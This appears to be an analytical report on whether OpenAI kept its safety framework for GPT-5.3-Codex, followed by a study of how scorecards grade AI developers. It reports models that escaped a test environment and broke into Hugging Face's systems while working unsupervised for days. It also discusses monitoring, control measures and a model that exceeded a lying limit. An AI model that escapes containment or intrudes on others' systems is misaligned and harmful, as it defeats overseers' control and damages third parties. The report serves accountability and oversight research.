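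But this monitoring took place only after the model had acted, and OpenAI wrote that the monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI, the company argued that it did not need the safeguards, although saying that it had them would have been a much simpler answer if that were true.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

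If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute becomes one of fact. The system card contains evidence on both sides.

In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

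On the other side, OpenAI counted a scenario as complete if the model succeeded in just one of 16 attempts, and the simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack. The security company Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attacks, and it completed none. It also sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite being told not to. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding, since the model must be able to carry out an attack serious enough to count as a High risk, deceiving people if necessary.

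OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, or tests of related skills. It said internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The system card names one proxy, TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. According to Mowshowitz, the model scored 77.3% on it, up from 64% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not state what score would have indicated long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability.

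The advisory group therefore had to rely on judgement. Its members can see much more than outsiders, so their view deserves some weight. But OpenAI's leaders appoint them, and the group's reasoning is not public.

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI broke its framework even under the company's own reading of it, because if OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy, it should have assumed that the model had it. The framework contains no such rule, but OpenAI had just followed one for hacking, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that level of capability. For autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as enough to assume that the model did not have it, and the system card does not explain the difference.

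In 2025 OpenAI moved autonomy from the risks it tracks most closely to those it is still studying, which have no High or Critical levels. Mowshowitz objected at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because autonomy was "emerging rapidly". The change may help explain why OpenAI had no threshold for autonomy ten months later.

### Why better tests would not settle it

Assume that the safeguards were missing and that OpenAI used the model on a large scale. OpenAI then broke its framework if a High rating is enough to require the safeguards. If OpenAI's reading is right, it broke the framework only if the model had long-range autonomy. Let *m* be the chance that a fair-minded judge would adopt the critics' reading, and *a* the chance that the model had long-range autonomy:

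- chance of a breach = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

The table uses invented figures for three readers who agree on the facts but not on the wording.

| Chance that the model had autonomy | Reader who gives the critics' reading 90% | Reader who gives it 60% | Reader who gives it 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 72% | 44% |
| 0%, after perfect tests find none | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 100%, after perfect tests find it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

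If perfect tests showed that the model had no autonomy, the gap between the first and last readers would grow from 49 percentage points to 70. Each would be left with their original view of the sentence, which the tests can't change because the model is equally likely to be autonomous whatever OpenAI meant by the table row. In the terms used earlier, the likelihood ratio is 1.

If the tests found autonomy, all three readers would agree there had been a breach, but they would still disagree about the wording. So they would have the same argument about the next High model that lacked autonomy.

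To settle the meaning, outsiders would need evidence that isn't public, such as drafts of the framework, internal guidance from before February, or OpenAI's explanation of the disputed row to its staff. An email from 2025 that described autonomy as a condition, for example, would strongly support OpenAI's reading.

### The Hugging Face incident and the Critical threshold

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models had reportedly worked without human direction for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI reads its framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for a High model with that ability.

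Even so, the incident does not prove a breach, because the row covers "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test isn't one. In *Pacing model development*, OpenAI said that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. This gap looks like a breach if a test counts as internal deployment; otherwise, it was a serious weakness that the row did not address.

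A separate dispute concerned whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

Johnston's doubt about whether the flaws were severe enough applies to only one of the two routes to a Critical rating, exploiting unknown flaws. The framework does not mention severity for the other route, devising a new kind of attack on a hardened target. It lists using newly found flaws as an example of a novel operation, and the July models had used such a flaw. The critics' case is therefore stronger on this second route, but OpenAI could still dispute whether Hugging Face qualified as a hardened target, because the framework does not define "hardened".

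OpenAI answered only indirectly. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. So it had not rated the unreleased model Critical, but it did not explain why or say whether it had assessed the model at all. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since deactivated the model and had learned of the break-in only a week after it happened.

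### Did OpenAI halt work on Astra?

OpenAI's post of 7 August was mainly about Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. The company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. After the July incident, it had already paused some training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, then restarted it on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

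The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development", but OpenAI paused only part of its work. The partial pause may still have complied, because the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The August post listed several such controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had finished specifying them before continuing each piece of work.

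OpenAI acted before it was certain, as it had with the hacking rating in February. It reported that the pause delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. Its response is good evidence that OpenAI takes the Critical threshold seriously, but much weaker evidence that it followed a different rule, for a different model, six months earlier.

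### What July can reveal about February

The July incident does not prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI's models were improving quickly. If GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, a more capable model would almost certainly have had it in July, but a July model might well have had it even if GPT-5.3-Codex did not.

If the incident had a 95% chance of happening if GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous and an 80% chance if it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2. That would raise a 30% chance that the model was autonomous to only 34%. The incident also can't change what the framework's wording meant in February.

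Later events could reveal more about the quality of OpenAI's tests. If OpenAI had used the same proxies to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked long-range autonomy, and the model had then worked alone for days, outsiders would have good reason to distrust the February result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, hints at this problem. It reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. However, that model was also a later one, and the failures were unwanted actions, so they do not show that the tests had underestimated its abilities.

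### Four verdicts

After checking whether a developer kept a commitment, an outsider can use a four-level scale to state the result for most allegations. In this case, neither "OpenAI broke its framework" nor "questions remain about OpenAI's framework" describes the result well.

| Verdict | When it applies | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Breach shown by the developer's own documents | The commitment is clear, and the developer has published facts that contradict it | "The company did not do what its framework required." |
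| Breach on one reading | The important facts are well established, but the commitment has more than one reasonable meaning | "If the framework means this, the company broke it. The company says it means something else." |
| Doubt raised | There is real evidence of a breach, but an important fact is missing | "The company has not shown that it kept this commitment, and there is reason to ask." |
| No conclusion possible | The public evidence is about equally likely whether or not the company complied | "Public evidence does not show whether the company kept this commitment." |

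To choose between the top two verdicts, the outsider can imagine a capable lawyer for the company who accepts every fact it has published. The first verdict applies if the lawyer could not reasonably deny the breach. The second applies if the lawyer could offer a different reading of the company's rules that a fair-minded person might accept. The reading has to be reasonable, because otherwise a company could escape the first verdict by calling its own rules ambiguous.

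xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which failed a numerical limit by a wide margin, is a clearer breach than anything in this case and belongs at or very near the top. The claim that OpenAI should have rated the July models Critical belongs under "doubt raised", as does the question of whether it assessed Astra for loss of control, given the missing risk tiers. No conclusion is possible about whether OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards before it continued work on Astra.

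GPT-5.3-Codex is a breach on one reading, and that reading is the more natural one. A fair verdict could be worded like this:

*OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Its framework lists misalignment safeguards for such models when the company uses them widely, and OpenAI has not claimed that it had them. On the most natural reading, this was a breach. OpenAI says the safeguards are needed only for models with long-range autonomy. On that reading a breach is unproven, but OpenAI had no robust test to show that the model lacked this ability.*

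This wording leaves out OpenAI's motives. Gallagher files the case under "Evading the rules", which implies that OpenAI chose its interpretation to avoid a duty. The timing makes that plausible, but the company may instead have written a careless table and noticed the problem late.

The wording also does not imply that the release was dangerous. The disputed safeguards concern OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.3-Codex, and there is no public evidence that this use caused harm.

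Outsiders could reach a firm verdict because OpenAI volunteered in the card that its monitoring was inadequate for a formal report, that it lacked a robust autonomy test and that its wording was open to another reading. Without these disclosures, they could have said little more than "doubt raised". Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that SB 53 ends up punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not having met them.

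### Has anyone with authority ruled?

No ruling on the February allegation had become public by early December 2026. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI cites laws other than SB 53, so a court could decide that case without interpreting the disputed row. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

The July incident did not produce a ruling either, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it did not trigger any disclosure rule under SB 53. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted mandatory monitoring during training and testing. One expert told the reporter that the added costs could also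 protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

OpenAI promised in the GPT-5.3-Codex card to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. On 18 August it still described the next revision as future work. If the new version states that the safeguards depend on autonomy, outsiders can judge later models, though not GPT-5.3-Codex, against a clearer rule.

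## Grading many developers at once

The verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex covered one company and one row of a table, but some graders compare a dozen companies at once and give each a percentage or a letter. These grades are quick to read, but few of them measure whether a company followed its safety framework.

### How graders build a score

A grader begins by choosing indicators, the questions to ask about every company. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. They kept the White House's wording, so each question matches something the companies promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and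 nuclear power and applied them to twelve safety frameworks.

Graders then collect evidence. Wang's team used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, used more kinds of evidence for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its staff gathered company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent nine companies a 35-question survey. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked companies to report on their own transparency and compiled the information themselves for six that did not.

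Scoring takes judgement even when the only answers are yes and no. Two members of Wang's team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. The Future of Life Institute gave its evidence to seven outside experts, who assigned letter grades in the areas they knew best.

Graders also have to decide how much each indicator counts. Stelling and colleagues used fixed weights. The institute let each expert weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit, then averaged six areas equally, so its area on safety frameworks is a sixth of the final grade. Some graders also invite replies. The Transparency Index team, for example, works with companies to clarify their practices before publishing.

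The Seoul Commitment Tracker, by the Midas Project (2025), graded sixteen companies on whether they met the 10 February 2025 deadline for publishing the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and on how good those frameworks were.

| Scorecard | Companies | What it mainly measures | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, December 2025 | 12 | Quality of the text | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
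| Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | 13 | Amount disclosed | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | 16 | Public evidence of adherence to the White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | 16 | Adherence to the Seoul commitments, and quality of the text | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 | A mixture of text, disclosure, test results and conduct | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

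### Text, disclosure and adherence

A grade for a framework's text shows how much a company has promised. The median score in Stelling and colleagues' study was 18%, but a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had kept them.

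A developer whose framework gets a low grade for its text may still follow it more closely than a developer with a high grade follows its own. Cohere's framework scored 8%, but Cohere may do everything in it, while Anthropic has made far more promises that it could break. A text grade also applies to only one version of a framework, as Zhu notes, and several companies have revised theirs since December 2025.

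A company can be exceptionally open and still not have kept a central safety commitment. The Transparency Index covers matters such as training data, energy use and customers, and IBM's 95 is the highest score any company has received. Yet IBM is one of the Seoul signatories that were missing from METR's list of companies with a safety framework.

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring adherence, but they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promises they studied also predate most safety frameworks.

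The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen Seoul signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of their commitment. That finding is about adherence, but the project's letter grades also reflect other criticisms, such as vague risk thresholds.

Only one of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index is explicitly about adherence to a safety pledge, and it also concerns the Seoul commitments. It is one of ten indicators in its area, so if the experts weighted all ten equally, it would determine less than 2% of a company's overall grade. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, though doing so is not in itself a breach. None of the five scorecards systematically checks whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

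### When a company publishes nothing

Graders have to decide how to treat missing information, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader checks ten items. Developer A discloses four and passes all four, while Developer B discloses all ten and passes seven. If the grader leaves out undisclosed items, A scores 100% and B scores 70%, but if the grader counts them as failures, A drops to 40% and ranks below B.

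| How the grader treats missing items | Developer A | Developer B | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | 70% | B |
| Leaves them out | 100% | 70% | A |
| Reports the possible range | 40–100% | 70% | Unknown |

The range comes from assuming the worst and then the best about every missing item:

- lowest possible score = items passed ÷ all items
- highest possible score = (items passed + items not disclosed) ÷ all items

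Developer A is better than B only if it would pass at least four of its six undisclosed items. If it would pass three, the two are equal. Companies have some reason to hide bad results, so A would probably do worse on its undisclosed items than on its disclosed ones, but the score doesn't show how much worse.

Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as a zero. Apple's 13% therefore means that the researchers found sufficient evidence for 4 of the 30 items, and it doesn't show that Apple broke the other 26. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without publishing proof.

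Whether a zero is fair depends on what the company promised. Seven of the 30 questions come from the commitment to report publicly, and a company that publishes nothing has failed those by definition. The other 23 come from commitments that did not include a promise to publish evidence. For example, eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but a company with excellent security might have good reason not to describe it publicly. Some of the eleven also mostly don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect.

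Items that don't apply to a company cause a similar problem. Four of the 30 items concern watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made audio and images. Wang's team counted these as met for companies whose models don't generate audio or images, including Anthropic. Anthropic met 24 items, or 80%, compared with 23, or 77%, for Google. Without those four items, Anthropic's score is 20 out of 26, also 77%, and its lead over Google almost disappears.

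*Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how companies document changes to models already in use, handles such items better. It removes inapplicable questions from the maximum score. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers also tried to disprove that result, since a poor search might have caused it.

The Future of Life Institute set no common rule for missing evidence, and its experts handled such gaps differently. When they graded how well companies protect whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much this disagreement affected the average grades.

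A grader could avoid much of this trouble by publishing three numbers for each company: how many commitments the evidence shows it kept, how many it shows it broke, and how many remain unknown. Apple's first number would be 4, and readers could see how many of the other 26 commitments were broken and how many remain unknown.

### Does grading punish openness?

A developer can draw more criticism by disclosing more in its system card. In the July 2026 index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. OpenAI said that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute criticised this and advised OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use. It gave no other company that advice, although others may have done the same or worse without disclosing it.

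The usual reply is that counting silence as failure removes the advantage of secrecy. To see how far this works, suppose Developer A knows that it failed a fifth item and is deciding whether to publish the result.

| How the grader treats missing items | A's score if it hides the failure | A's score if it publishes the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 100% | 80% |
| As failures | 40% | 40% |

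If the grader leaves out missing items, A loses 20 points by disclosing its failure. If the grader counts them as failures, A gets the same score whether or not it discloses. The published failure can still end up in a headline or a lawsuit, so A may sensibly prefer to hide it. A grader who wanted to reward candour would have to give a disclosed failure more credit than a missing item, or grade disclosure separately. The Transparency Index grades disclosure separately, so a company can earn points for disclosing a test result, whether good or bad.

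OpenAI's openness did not stop the institute from ranking it first for risk assessment. The company earned that rank partly by testing for a wider range of dangers and using more outside testers. Companies that supply more information also tend to do better overall. In July 2026, the five companies that answered the institute's survey ranked above the four that didn't. Wan and colleagues likewise found considerably higher scores among companies that wrote their own transparency reports.

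This pattern may arise because answering questions earns a company credit for things graders would otherwise miss, or because companies with better practices are more willing to answer. Meta and xAI show why the cause is hard to identify. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI had answered the survey and came fourth, while Meta had not and came sixth. By July 2026, Meta had started answering and risen to fourth, while xAI had stopped and fallen to seventh. But Meta had also published a more detailed framework, and the experts had criticised xAI over Grok's sexualised images of real people, so the survey may have had little to do with either change.

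Companies can stop cooperating if they believe that cooperation hurts them. Only 30% of the companies that the Transparency Index team contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score fell from 58 to about 41 over the same period, but the team had changed the indicators and made several stricter, so the drop alone does not show that companies became that much more secretive.

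### Why graders disagree

Graders often disagree because they measure different things. In 2025, SaferAI rated Meta's risk management slightly above Google DeepMind's, at 22% and 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked Google DeepMind third and Meta fifth. The two graders hardly disagreed about safety frameworks, the area of the index closest to what SaferAI rated, where the institute gave both companies a D+. Google DeepMind ranked higher in the index because it did better in other areas, such as information sharing.

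Agreement between scorecards can also mislead. Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first, but the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Its experts did their own scoring, so the two results are partly independent. The White House study and the Transparency Index also share two authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, and use a similar method. An outsider should therefore not count these four scorecards as four independent assessments.

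Converting scores to letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. The lower score is still listed as a C+ in one passage of the July report.

Grades can also be out of date when they are published. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes xAI's score of 14 out of 100 to the company sharing nothing about its training data, the risks of its models or its steps to reduce them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the score was for Grok 3. When the index came out in December 2025, xAI had already published cards with safety results for several newer models, including the one that exceeded its limit on lying.

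Companies sometimes reject the basis of a grade. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open models like its own, and that businesses that download them can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard for a company that lets anyone download the weights. But releasing open models does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since Meta has also released open models and has published a framework.

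Axios also noted that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns. Their views probably influenced what the index covers. A sixth of the grade is for "existential safety", which is about controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above D+ in this area. Readers who care only about whether companies follow their frameworks can ignore it and look up the evidence on individual commitments, which the institute publishes in an appendix.
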